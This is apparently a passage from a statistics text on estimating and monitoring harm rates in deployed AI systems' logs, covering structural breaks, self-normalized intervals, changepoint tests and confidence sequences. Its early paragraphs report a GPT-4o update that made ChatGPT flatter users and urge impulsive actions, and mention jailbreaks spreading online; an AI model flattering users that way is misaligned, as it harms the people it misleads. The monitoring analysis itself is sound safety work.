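Companies cause many of the changes themselves. A new model, a new system prompt or a new safeguard can move the harm rate within hours, and the company usually knows the date. It also knows when it replaced the model that labels the log. If the new judge has a false-positive rate of 0.2% and the old one had 0.1%, the measured rate rises by about 0.1 percentage points although the outputs are no more harmful. (Correcting for label errors removes this step only if the analyst has measured each judge's error rates.)

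Other changes come from users and have no release date. A launch in a new country or the start of a school term gradually changes who uses the system. A jailbreak that spreads online can raise the harm rate for a few days until the company blocks it. If similar bursts recur at a steady frequency, we can treat them as ordinary dependence in a log covering many months, but in a one-week log a single burst looks like a lasting change.

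A deployed system can change several times in a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A log of that week would contain responses from the old model, the new model, the new model with a different prompt and then the old model again, with two transition periods when different users had different versions.

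OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and its account gives no rate. If the rate of sycophantic answers had doubled from 1% to 2% for four days (invented numbers), the average for April would have been 1.13%, though the rate on each day was either 1% or 2%. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It also tests candidate models on small groups of users, so a log can mix models even between releases.

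Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a messier case, though it concerned answer quality rather than harm. On 5 August 2025, a bug began sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Two more bugs had appeared on 25 and 26 August, so the three overlapped. Engineers deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, but it did not reach Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud until 16 September.

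If misrouted requests had been three times as likely to produce harm (again an invented number), the overall harm rate would have been 1.6% above normal in early August and 32% above normal in the worst hour. Splitting the log at model updates would have missed the jump, because a routine load-balancing adjustment caused it. Complaints spiked the same day as the adjustment, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two.

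The bug also created dependence between requests, because routing was "sticky" and a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server for follow-ups. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. In a log that pools platforms, a shift in traffic between them could therefore change the harm rate without any change to the model.

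### A break halfway through the log

In an invented log of 100,000 independent records, each record has a 0.5% chance of being harmful in the first half and a 1.5% chance in the second, so the average chance is 1%. On average, the first half contains 250 harms and the second half 750.

Self-normalization compares the running harm count with an even pace. At the midpoint, an even pace would give 500 harms, but the log has only about 250. The difference $D_t$ therefore falls steadily to about −250 and then climbs back to zero. If $\delta$ is the size of the break, here 0.01, then $D_t\approx-\delta t/2$ in the first half. The squares in that half add up to about $\delta^2n^3/96$, and the second half contributes the same amount, which gives

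$$W\approx\frac{1}{n^2}\times\frac{2\,\delta^2n^3}{96}=\frac{n\,\delta^2}{48},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{45.4\,W}{n}}\approx\delta\sqrt{\frac{45.4}{48}}=0.97\,\delta .$$

The half-width is 0.97 percentage points. The length of the log cancels out, so collecting more data doesn't narrow the interval. The break contributes about 0.208 to $W$, and sampling noise only about 0.002.

In the block bootstrap, the harm count of a block differs from $b\hat p$ partly by chance and partly because the rate in its half of the log is $\delta/2$ away from the average. Ignoring the few blocks that straddle the break, the variance estimate is

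$$\hat\sigma_b^2\approx\overline{p(1-p)}+\frac{b\,\delta^2}{4}=0.009875+50\times0.000025=0.0111$$

for blocks of 50, where the bar denotes the average over the two halves. The half-width is $1.96\sqrt{0.0111/100{,}000}$, or 0.065 percentage points. The break has widened the interval by only 6%. Longer blocks make more of it:

| Method | Half-width, 100,000 records (percentage points) | Half-width, 10 million records (percentage points) |
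|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0.062 | 0.006 |
| Block bootstrap, blocks of 50 | 0.065 | 0.007 |
| Block bootstrap, blocks of 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Block bootstrap, blocks of 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.032 |
| t-interval, 8 batches | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Self-normalization | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The choice between half-widths of 0.065 and 0.97 percentage points depends on what the analyst wants to know. For the average rate over the period, the bootstrap interval of 0.935% to 1.065% is about right, with roughly 96% coverage. The self-normalized interval of 0.03% to 1.97% also contains the average but is about 16 times as wide as necessary.

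The present rate of 1.5% is far outside the bootstrap interval. The self-normalized interval contains it only because the break came early enough. If the rate rises by $\delta$ after a fraction $\tau$ of a long log, the half-width is about $3.89\,\tau(1-\tau)\,\delta$, while the present rate is $\tau\delta$ above the average. The interval therefore misses the present rate whenever less than about 26% of the log comes after the break. With a break after 90,000 of the 100,000 records, the self-normalized interval would run from about 0.25% to 0.95%. A very wide interval is a useful warning that something changed, but a moderately wide one may not contain the present rate.

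To estimate a future rate, an analyst who expects no further changes can use the second half of the log. If more updates like this one are coming, the log contains only two examples of the rates they might produce, 0.5% and 1.5%. Treating those as two independent draws gives a t-interval for the long-run average that extends 6.4 percentage points to each side, and the 100,000 records do almost nothing to narrow it.

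### Splitting the log at known changes

If the analyst knows when the break happened, analyzing the two halves separately mostly solves the problem. The second half alone gives an interval of 1.39% to 1.61% for the present rate. The difference between the halves is 1.0 points, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.12. In a log with serial dependence, the analyst would apply a block bootstrap or self-normalization to each half. For the second half of this log, self-normalization would give an average half-width of about 0.14 points, compared with 0.11 for the usual formula.

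Zhao and Li (2013), in *Inference for modulated stationary processes*, show how to combine periods with different means. If period $j$ has $n_j$ records, an estimated harm rate $\hat p_j$ and a weight $\beta_j$ chosen by the analyst, the combined estimate is $\sum_j\beta_j\hat p_j$. For a harm indicator, their formula for its squared standard error becomes

$$\tau^2\sum_j\frac{\beta_j^2\,\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}{n_j},$$

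where $\tau^2$ is the factor by which dependence increases the variance. Weights of ½ and ½ give the average over two equal periods, and weights of −1 and 1 give the change between them. The formula uses the same $\tau^2$ for every period. That is questionable after a new safeguard, which could break up runs of harmful answers as well as lower the rate, so it would be safer to estimate each period's variance separately.

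During a gradual rollout, no single date separates the old system from the new one, so it is better to store the version of the model, system prompt and judge with every record and group the log by version. Frequent updates still leave little data for each version. If 100,000 records with a 1% harm rate were split equally among ten versions, each version's interval would extend about 0.2 percentage points to each side even if the records were independent.

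### A constant rate with changing variance

Some changes affect the noise but not the rate. Zhao (2011), in *A self-normalized confidence interval for the mean*, constructs an interval for a series whose mean is constant while its variance changes over time. The method requires the total variance to be nearly the same in every block of the series. It allows regular differences between day and night if each block covers the same number of whole days. Zhao also applies the idea to the difference between two means when the mean changes in steps.

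Zhao and Li call the equal-variance condition "rather restrictive", because it essentially requires the block averages to behave like independent draws from one distribution. Their own model is

$$X_i=\mu+\sigma_ie_i,$$

where the $e_i$ are stationary and the $\sigma_i$ can change in almost any way that isn't too erratic. The interval is $\bar X\pm1.96\,\hat\tau\,V/n$, with $V^2=\sum_i(X_i-\bar X)^2$ and an estimate $\hat\tau$ of the effect of dependence. Dividing by $V$ removes the unknown $\sigma_i$ but not $\tau$, which the analyst has to estimate separately.

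The model doesn't add much for individual harm records. The variance of a harm indicator is $p(1-p)$, so if the rate is constant, the variance is too. The interval then reduces to the usual one multiplied by $\hat\tau$. The model could be more useful for a series of daily harm rates, which are noisier on days with little traffic.

The t-interval from a few long batches can handle changes in the degree of clustering if the harm rate is constant. None of these methods allows the rate itself to change within the period it covers. Even the confidence sequences in *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory* (Ge and Liu, 2026), which allow variance and dependence to change, require a mean without lasting trends or breaks.

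### Testing for breaks at unknown dates

If nobody recorded a change, the analyst can look for one by comparing the harm rates before and after every possible date. Judging whether the largest difference exceeds the noise again involves the long-run variance. *Nuisance Parameters Free Changepoint Detection in Non-stationary Series*, a 2018 paper, notes that a break usually makes analysts overestimate this variance, which makes the test less likely to detect the break.

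The normalizer $W$ has an extreme form of this problem. At the midpoint of the example log, $D_t^2/n$ is about 0.625 and $W$ is about 0.208, a ratio of 3. A break ten times as large would give the same ratio, because both quantities grow with the square of the break.

Zhao, Jiang and Shao (2021), in *Segmenting Time Series via Self-Normalization*, avoid this by computing a separate normalizer on each side of the candidate date. For a harm rate, their statistic is

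$$T(k)=\frac{D_k^2}{n\,V_k},$$

where $V_k$ adds up the squared departures from an even pace within the first $k$ records and within the rest, each measured against its own side's harm rate, and divides the total by $n^2$. A single break at $k$ no longer affects the denominator. In the example, $V_k$ at the midpoint averages about 0.0008, so the ratio is about 760. Without a break, the same comparison of typical sizes would give 3. The test takes the largest $T(k)$ over all dates, and if that exceeds a threshold, the date where it occurs is the estimate of when the change happened.

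This test works for one break, but a second break inflates the normalizer on its side of the log. Zhao and colleagues therefore apply the test within many local windows of different sizes, some of which should contain only one break. The R package *SNSeg* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) implements the procedure.

The earlier self-normalized test, which doesn't use local windows, can fail when there are several jumps. Heinrichs and Mies (2026), in *Self-normalised change point tests that remain pivotal under non-stationarity*, simulated series of 500 observations with independent errors of constant variance. The test detected a change in every series with one jump but in none of the series with three. An incident like OpenAI's, where a model is released, patched and withdrawn within a week, also involves several jumps.

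Changing variance can also cause false alarms. The tests should have raised a false alarm in 5% of series without a jump. When the standard deviation tripled over 500 observations, the earlier test raised one in 8.6% of series if the observations were independent and in 15.1% if the errors were serially dependent. In a deliberately extreme design, with about 90% of the variance in the last tenth of the series, it raised a false alarm about half the time.

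Heinrichs and Mies explain the failure with a "variance clock". When the variance changes, the running total behaves like Brownian motion that speeds up and slows down. The greatest distance the path reaches doesn't depend on this clock, but an average of squared heights, such as $W$, does, because it depends on how long the path spends at each height.

Their alternative test uses the running harm count, which stays close to a straight line when the rate is constant and bends each time the rate changes. It measures the largest gap between the count and the best straight line, then compares it with the largest gap that remains after allowing extra breaks. With 500 independent observations and constant variance, the test detected three jumps in every series and raised no false alarms. It is less reliable in short series, and raised false alarms in 78% of series with 100 observations and the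 extreme variance pattern.

For rare harms, a test that finds no break is weak evidence that the rate was constant. The ChatGPT sample of Williams and colleagues contains about 26 flagged turns of unsafe self-harm assistance. If the rate had doubled halfway through, the two halves would contain about 9 and 17 flagged turns on average. Even if the analyst knew where to split the log and the harms were independent, a test at the 5% level would detect the doubling only about 40% of the time.

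If the test finds a break and the analyst splits the log at the estimated date, ordinary confidence intervals for each side somewhat overstate how precisely the harm rate is known. This is because the analyst has picked a point where the two sides look especially different. The effect hardly matters for a break as large as the one in the example, but it can matter for one that barely passes the threshold.

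### Correlations that fade too slowly

Both methods can also fail on a stationary log if it has long memory, meaning that the correlation between records $k$ places apart falls roughly like $k^{2H-2}$, where the Hurst index $H$ is between ½ and 1. The standard error of the harm rate then shrinks like $n^{H-1}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. With $H=0.8$, halving the standard error takes 32 times as much data instead of four times as much.

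The block bootstrap does especially badly here. In a million-record log whose correlations follow the standard long-memory model with $H=0.8$, a nominal 95% interval built from blocks of 100 records would contain the true harm rate only about 10% of the time. A rough calculation puts coverage for self-normalization at 70% to 75%. This is below 95% because the correct critical value depends on $H$ and is larger than 45.4.

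Bai, Taqqu and Zhang (2016), in *A unified approach to self-normalized block sampling*, get the critical value from the log without estimating $H$. For a harm rate, the method works like this:

1. Take every overlapping stretch of $b$ consecutive records.
2. In each stretch, count the harms, subtract $b\hat p$, and divide by a normalizer computed from that stretch alone.
3. Find the values $q_1$ and $q_2$ with 2.5% of these ratios below and above them.
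4. Report the interval from $\hat p-q_2\sqrt{W/n}$ to $\hat p-q_1\sqrt{W/n}$, where $W$ comes from the whole log.

The method works because the ratio has nearly the same distribution in a long stretch as in the whole log. The unknown scale cancels within each stretch, and the ratios automatically reflect the strength of the memory. Bai and colleagues prove the method valid for large classes of stationary series with short or long memory.

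One drawback is that the analyst has to choose a block length again. Rare harms are also a problem, because any stretch of records with no harm has a normalizer of zero. If the harm rate is 0.01% and the records are independent, about 90% of stretches of 1,000 records contain no harm.

### Why a drifting rate can look like long memory

In practice it may be hard to tell whether a log has long memory or a rate that moved. Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, show that breaks in the mean add the same positive amount to every sample autocovariance, at least at lags that are short compared with the series. If a share $r_j$ of the log has the rate $p_j$, the amount is

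$$d^*=\sum_{i<j}r_ir_j(p_i-p_j)^2 ,$$

which is simply the variance of the rate over the log. It arises because the sample autocovariances measure deviations from the overall mean. Two records from the second half of the example log both tend to be above that mean, whether they are one place apart or a thousand.

For the break from 0.5% to 1.5%, $d^*$ is 0.000025, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.0025. In 100,000 records, this correlation would be indistinguishable from noise, since the standard error of a sample autocorrelation is about 0.003. In ten million records, the standard error is ten times smaller, so a plot would show a small but clear correlation that hardly fades over many thousands of lags, even though the records are independent.

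Each additional lag in a variance estimate adds to this contamination. In the example, a bandwidth of 50 inflates the estimated long-run variance by 13%, and a bandwidth of 1,000 multiplies it by about 3.5. Casini and colleagues conclude that the problem is worst for methods with long bandwidths, including fixed-$b$ methods. Self-normalization uses the longest bandwidth possible, which is why its interval in the break example was so much wider than the bootstrap's.

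One remedy is to estimate autocovariances within short windows of the series, measuring deviations from each window's own mean, and then average the results. An abrupt change in the harm rate then affects only the windows that contain it. The analyst must also choose the window length. If the log really has long memory, subtracting the window means also removes slow fluctuations that belong in the standard error of the process rate, so the interval would be too narrow.

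The analyst can better separate the two explanations by using the version labels. If the lingering correlation disappears when the analyst measures deviations from each version's own harm rate, the updates probably caused it. If it remains, the log may have long memory, or its users may have changed in ways nobody recorded. Even if the analyst can't tell which, they can still publish a rate for each week, with an interval for that week's average, instead of one rate for the whole period.

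## Can the interval be checked repeatedly as the log grows?

The intervals described so far are valid only for a single log length fixed in advance. A team that watches a deployment usually recomputes the harm rate every day and acts when it looks bad enough or good enough. Doing this with an ordinary, block-bootstrap or self-normalized 95% interval raises the chance of a mistake far above 5%. A confidence sequence avoids this problem by using wider intervals that are all correct together with the stated probability, however often the team looks. Self-normalized confidence sequences for time series date from November 2026, but for a harm rate they can need almost twice as many records as a version that estimates the long-run variance.

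### Why daily looks cause errors

Suppose the process rate is exactly 1%. Each evening a team computes a 95% interval from all the records so far. It rolls the model back if the whole interval lies above 1% and expands the rollout if the whole interval lies below. The interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate on any given evening, but the chance of at least one unjustified decision grows with repeated checks, to about 28% over 30 evenings and about 46% over a year. These figures already assume that the team knows the true standard error, so a better variance estimate would not lower them.

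If the team keeps checking the interval indefinitely, the interval will eventually exclude the true harm rate. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the estimate's error keeps returning to about $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$ standard errors, which grows extremely slowly but eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the standard error, including 1.96.

A fixed-length interval $C_n$ satisfies $P(p\in C_n)\ge0.95$ separately for each $n$. A confidence sequence satisfies

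$$P(p\in C_n\text{ for every }n)\ge0.95 .$$

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that this is equivalent to 95% coverage whenever the analyst stops and for whatever reason. The team can therefore change its plans along the way. For instance, if the interval falls below 1%, the team can keep collecting records to find out whether the rate is also below 0.5%.

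### How much wider the intervals are

Most confidence sequences for a mean have the same centre as an ordinary interval but extend more standard errors to each side:

| When the team may look | Standard errors to each side |
|---|---|
| Once, on a date fixed in advance | 1.96 |
| On 30 fixed dates, splitting the 5% equally among them | 3.14 |
| At any time from day 1 to day 30 | 2.97 |
| At any time from day 1, with no end date | 2.80 on day 1, 3.35 on day 30, 3.52 on day 100 |

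The third row uses a method from *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026), which gives up coverage after a chosen end date to get narrower intervals before it. Its multiple of 2.97 is an approximation calculated for this example. The last row follows a formula in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021). With $m$ records on the first day, the multiple after $n$ records is $\sqrt{7.8+\log(n/m)}$. It starts lower than 2.97 and ends higher, because any sequence that is tighter at some times has to be looser at others.

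These two papers prove their results for independent records and for martingale-type dependence, which a bursty log generally doesn't have. But the multiples come from Brownian motion, so they should carry over to a weakly dependent log if the standard error uses a good estimate of the long-run variance. If the records come in independent conversations, the analyst can use the cluster standard error instead. For the earlier log of a million interleaved turns, three cluster standard errors give a half-width of 0.057 percentage points, compared with 0.038 for a single planned look.

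Some confidence sequences avoid estimating the variance by assuming it is as large as possible. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide when to stop drawing independent answers to a prompt. The half-width depends only on the number of samples. At 10,000 samples it is 1.8 percentage points, which is far too wide for a harm rate near 1%.

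Gnettner and Kirch (2025), in *A new and flexible class of sharp asymptotic time-uniform confidence sequences*, let the analyst choose how the width changes over time. The simplest member of their family is

$$\hat p_n\pm1.36\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\left(1+\frac mn\right),$$

where 1.36 is the 95% point of the greatest height of a Brownian bridge, familiar from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The analyst picks $m$, and the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary one when the log reaches $m$ records. It then extends 2.72 standard errors to each side. In this version the half-width never falls below $1.36\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt m$, but other members of the family shrink to zero.

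Gnettner and Kirch write out the theory for independent records and note that it also holds for stationary, weakly dependent series if $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the long-run variance. The analyst then has to choose a bandwidth or block length again. If a log starts without any harm, the variance estimate is zero at first. They treat it as infinite until it becomes positive, so the first intervals are uninformative instead of having zero width.

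### Self-normalizing the whole sequence

Kutta and Shao developed the self-normalized alternative. The analyst first collects a burn-in of $m$ records without reporting anything. From then on, the interval after $n$ records is

$$\hat p_n\pm q\;g(n/m)\sqrt{\frac{W_n}{n}},\qquad n\ge m .$$

Here $W_n$ is a normalizer, $g$ is a factor that grows slowly with the log's length, and $q$ is a critical value. The unknown $\sigma$ cancels as in the fixed-length method, but here it must cancel along the whole path. To find $q$, which is the same for every log, the analyst simulates Brownian paths, computes the largest value of the ratio on each path after the burn-in, and takes the 95th percentile of those maxima.

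The chance that all the intervals are correct approaches 95% as the burn-in $m$ gets longer, just as the chance that a single interval is correct approaches 95% as the sample grows. Kutta and Shao assume a stationary series in which the influence of past random inputs fades exponentially. The Markov chain from the earlier examples satisfies this assumption, but a series whose correlations fade as a power of the lag may not.

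They propose two normalizers. The forward normalizer is simply the fixed-length one, recomputed as each record arrives. In terms of the Bartlett estimate of the long-run variance, its bandwidth always equals the current length of the log, so it never settles down. Over an unlimited period it can become arbitrarily small, which would make the interval far too narrow. The growth factor has to allow for this, and Kutta and Shao use

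$$g(x)=\log(e+\log x).$$

It equals 1 at the end of the burn-in, 1.61 when the log is ten times as long, and 1.99 when it is a hundred times as long.

The three-block normalizer keeps the bandwidth fixed at a length $\ell$ as the log grows, and Kutta and Shao recommend setting $\ell$ to a quarter of the burn-in. For a harm rate, the normalizer compares the number of harms in each stretch of $\ell$ consecutive records with the number expected at the overall rate, then squares and averages the differences. The other two blocks come from shorter stretches at the start and end of the log. A longer log contains more full stretches, which makes the average more stable, so a smaller growth factor of $2\sqrt{\log(e+\log x)}$ is enough. This factor rises by only 27% when the log is ten times as long as the burn-in, and by 41% when it is a hundred times as long.

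Setting $\ell=m$ would also be valid, but the average interval would widen for a while after the burn-in, even as records accumulated. With $\ell=m/4$, the average width fell throughout the period that Kutta and Shao simulated.

The forward normalizer needs only the history of published estimates, which helps when further calculations take a lot of computing or the raw data are private. This advantage matters little for a harm rate, because anyone who has the running rates can recover the number of harms in any stretch of the log by subtraction, and so can compute the three-block version too.

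Apart from its end terms, the three-block normalizer is half the variance estimate in a block bootstrap with blocks of $\ell$ records. Kutta and Shao themselves ask whether they are estimating the long-run variance "through the back door", and answer that they are only in a limited sense, very late in the sequence. The first intervals are computed while the normalizer is still very noisy, and the critical value allows for that noise. A method that plugs in an estimate of $\sigma$ needs the estimate to be accurate from the start.

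That is a good defence of the coverage, but the method is still not entirely free of tuning, because two analysts with the same log can get different intervals if they choose different burn-ins.

A burn-in that is too short can also leave the intervals too narrow however long the log grows. In the service with 1,000 interleaved conversations, related turns are at least 1,000 rows apart. With a burn-in of 4,000 rows, $\ell$ is 1,000, and the three-block normalizer gives no weight to those lags. As the log grows, the normalizer settles at the value for independent records, and the intervals stay too narrow by a factor of nearly two. This is consistent with the theory, which lets the burn-in grow without limit. The forward normalizer would eventually account for the dependence because its bandwidth keeps growing, but its early intervals would also be too narrow.

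### What the intervals cost for a mean

Kutta and Shao tested both versions on series in which each value was 0.6 times the previous one plus Gaussian noise. The long-run variance is then four times the variance of a single value, the same factor as in the Markov chain with a correlation of 0.6. After a burn-in of 500 observations, they computed an interval at every observation up to 50,000. A series counted as covered only if all of those intervals contained the true mean. They also recorded when each method first produced an interval with a total width of 0.15 standard deviations. These are the results from 2,000 series:

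| Method | All intervals correct | Median observations to reach the target width | Correct when stopped at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized, three-block | 94.75% | 13,177 | 100% |
| Self-normalized, forward | 94.25% | 14,689 | 99.9% |
| Gnettner and Kirch | 93.25% | 7,396 | 99.9% |
| Waudby-Smith and colleagues, for independent data | 23.5% | 1,588 | 87.0% |
| Flegal and Gong, for a single stop | 61.7% | 3,000 | 93.0% |

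The method for independent data does badly because its standard error is half what it should be. It reached the target after about as many observations as it did on truly independent data, where it needed 1,594 and had 95.05% coverage.

Flegal and Gong's 2015 method estimates the variance and is meant to be valid only when the interval first reaches the target width. Its coverage at that point was 93%. The method took about a hundred looks, and its 61.7% coverage at all of them together is close to the 63% that a correct ordinary interval would have over a hundred equally spaced looks. An analyst who knew the true variance and planned a single look would need about 2,700 observations to reach the target width.

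The most important comparison for harm rates is between self-normalization and Gnettner and Kirch's method, which estimated the long-run variance from batches of about $\sqrt n$ observations. Their method's coverage was 1.5 percentage points below that of the three-block method, but the three-block method needed 78% more observations and the forward method needed twice as many. With 2,000 series, the simulation error in each coverage figure is about half a percentage point, so the shortfall of Gnettner and Kirch's method from 95% is probably real, though small. Widening their intervals by about 4% would roughly correct it and would probably require less than 10% more observations.

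Kutta and Shao likewise describe the mean as a favourable setting for variance estimation, and they present the comparison as showing the disadvantage of self-normalization when the variance is fairly easy to estimate. A harm rate is a mean, but their main interest is in statistics such as quantiles, where the alternatives perform worse. If a judge gave each answer a severity score and the team tracked the median, a standard confidence sequence for independent data could fail badly. In the same kind of series, one such method had 46% simultaneous coverage for the median, compared with 94% for both self-normalized versions.

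We can translate the results into harm rates if the burn-in scales in proportion. For the Markov chain with a 1% harm rate, narrowing the interval to ±0.2 percentage points would take about 103,000 records with Gnettner and Kirch's method, 183,000 with the three-block method and 204,000 with forward self-normalization. Checking the interval only once, at a planned time, would take about 38,000.

These numbers are optimistic for all three sequential methods, because the burn-in of about 7,000 records would contain only about 28 bursts of harm. Kutta and Shao simulated Gaussian and moderately skewed data, for which the variance estimate is less noisy than it is with rare bursts. A method that treats the estimate as exact could therefore lose more coverage than the 1.75 points in the table. Self-normalization allows for noise in the normalizer, but only the kind that Brownian motion produces.

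The self-normalized methods can fail if the burn-in is too short. In the same Markov chain, 13% of logs contain no harm in their first 500 records, so their first interval has zero width and misses the true rate. Simultaneous coverage therefore can't exceed 87%, even if every later interval contains the true rate.

### When the dependence changes over time

Gnettner and Kirch's method and the self-normalized ones assume a stationary log. Ge and Liu relax this assumption. They start from a boundary that Waudby-Smith and colleagues used for independent data and replace the ordinary variance with a long-run variance estimate:

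$$\hat p_n\pm\hat\sigma_n\sqrt{\frac{nr^2+1}{n^2r^2}\,\log\!\left(\frac{nr^2+1}{0.05^2}\right)} .$$

The analyst chooses $r$ to make the interval tightest at a particular log length. The interval extends about 3.0 standard errors to each side at that length, and about 3.6 when the log is a hundred times longer.

The target is the running average of the records' harm probabilities, which equals the process rate if the probability is constant. The degree of clustering can change over the log, as long as the influence of earlier records fades quickly enough and the overall long-run variance stabilizes. This would allow for a service where harms become more clustered after a redesign but no more frequent.

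Ge and Liu are stricter about the harm rate itself. The average squared distance between the individual harm probabilities and their running average has to shrink to zero faster than the bandwidth grows. A four-day incident early in a log that continues for years meets this condition because its share of the log keeps shrinking, but a lasting change in the harm rate does not. Taken literally, the condition also excludes a permanent difference in harm rate between day and night, because that difference keeps the average squared distance from shrinking to zero.

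The condition is there because a lasting break inflates the long-run variance estimate, as in the earlier example. This would make the intervals too wide for the running average, which is a milder failure than making them too narrow.

Ge and Liu's method explicitly estimates the long-run variance. They prove that standard estimators, with bandwidths growing like $n^{1/3}$, converge fast enough. This requirement is demanding over an unlimited period, because an interval that is even slightly too narrow has infinitely many chances to miss the true value. They give an example of two sequences of intervals in which the ratio of the widths tends to one, yet one sequence has valid coverage and the other is almost certain to miss at some later time.

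In practice the choice of estimator seems to matter less than this suggests. In their simulations, four common ways of weighting the autocovariances gave similar widths and error rates, including for series with correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 between neighbours. With moderate dependence, the approximation became reasonable after about 50 observations. (None of the simulated series consisted of rare zeros and ones.)

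### Confidence sequences that allow any dependence

Another family of methods, based on martingales (mathematical models of a fair game), assumes neither stationarity nor weak dependence. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a monitor of this type for language-model outputs, built from known techniques.

Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the harm rate is above 1%. Each harmful record doubles the gambler's money, and each harmless one costs 1.01% of it. If every record has a 1% chance of being harmful given everything that came before, then the game is fair:

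$$0.01\times2+0.99\times0.9899=1 .$$

If the chances are lower, the gambler loses on average. Either way, by Ville's inequality, the probability that one dollar ever grows to 20 is at most one in 20. A team that raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it watches. If records are independent and the true rate is 2%, the alarm takes roughly 800 records.

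The test needs no assumption about dependence because the bet concerns each record's chance of harm given its past. For the same reason, it doesn't answer the usual question, which is about the process rate. In the Markov chain with a process rate of 1%, the chance of harm is 0.4% after a harmless record and 60.4% after a harmful one. A burst of five harms multiplies the gambler's money by 32. By a rough calculation, the money would reach 20 dollars at some point in about a third of logs, although the process rate never exceeds 1%. The alarm would then be false as a statement about the process rate, even though some records did have more than a 1% chance of harm.

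*Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022) allows a narrower kind of dependence than its title may suggest. It tests the hypothesis that every observation has the same expected value given the previous ones. Under that hypothesis, the variance can depend on past observations, but the harm rate cannot jump after each harmful record.

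Howard and colleagues turn the same idea into intervals. For outcomes between 0 and 1, they give an explicit 95% confidence sequence that is valid at every sample size, without a burn-in:

$$\hat p_n\pm\frac{1.7\sqrt{V_n\{\log\log(2V_n)+3.8\}}+3.4\log\log(2V_n)+13}{n}.$$

$V_n$ is the sum of the squared differences between each record and the harm rate among the records before it, or 1 if that sum is smaller than 1. For a log of 10,000 records with 100 harms, $V_n$ is about 99 and the half-width is 0.58 percentage points. With no harms, the upper limit is about $15/n$, or 0.15% for 10,000 records. That is four times the Clopper–Pearson limit, but it doesn't require the records to be independent.

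The interval covers the average of each record's harm probability given its past. If records are independent with a constant harm rate, this average is the process rate. In the Markov chain it is approximately

$$0.4\,p+0.6\,\hat p_n ,$$

so the target follows the observed rate. If the process rate is 1% but a log happens to have an unusually high rate of 1.4%, the target for that log is 1.24%. The interval has to allow for an error of only 0.16 points, not 0.4.

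For short logs, the formula is so conservative that the interval may still cover the process rate, but it becomes less conservative as the log grows. With a million records, a 1% harm rate and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, the half-width is 0.044 percentage points, about one true standard error of the harm rate. Even if it were checked just once, the interval would contain the process rate only about 69% of the time.

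An analyst who knew that the log was a Markov chain with a correlation of 0.6 could correct for this by making the interval 2.5 times as wide, because the observed rate is 40% as far from the target as it is from the process rate. But that brings back an assumption about dependence that is much stronger than weak dependence.

The moving target can still be what a team wants. Choe and Ramdas (2021) chose one in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* when comparing forecasts of baseball games and weather, because it let them avoid unverifiable assumptions about how outcomes arise. If an AI agent's installation has settled at a harm rate of 2%, the interval covers that rate, not the average over all installations. After a break in the harm rate, the interval covers the average risk up to now, and the team doesn't need to find when the break happened.

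The "past" can also include the prompt the model is about to answer. The same interval then covers the average probability that the model would respond harmfully to the prompts it received. A company could use this interval to monitor how risky its traffic has been so far. To predict next month's harm rate, it would still have to assume something about how similar next month's prompts will be to past ones.
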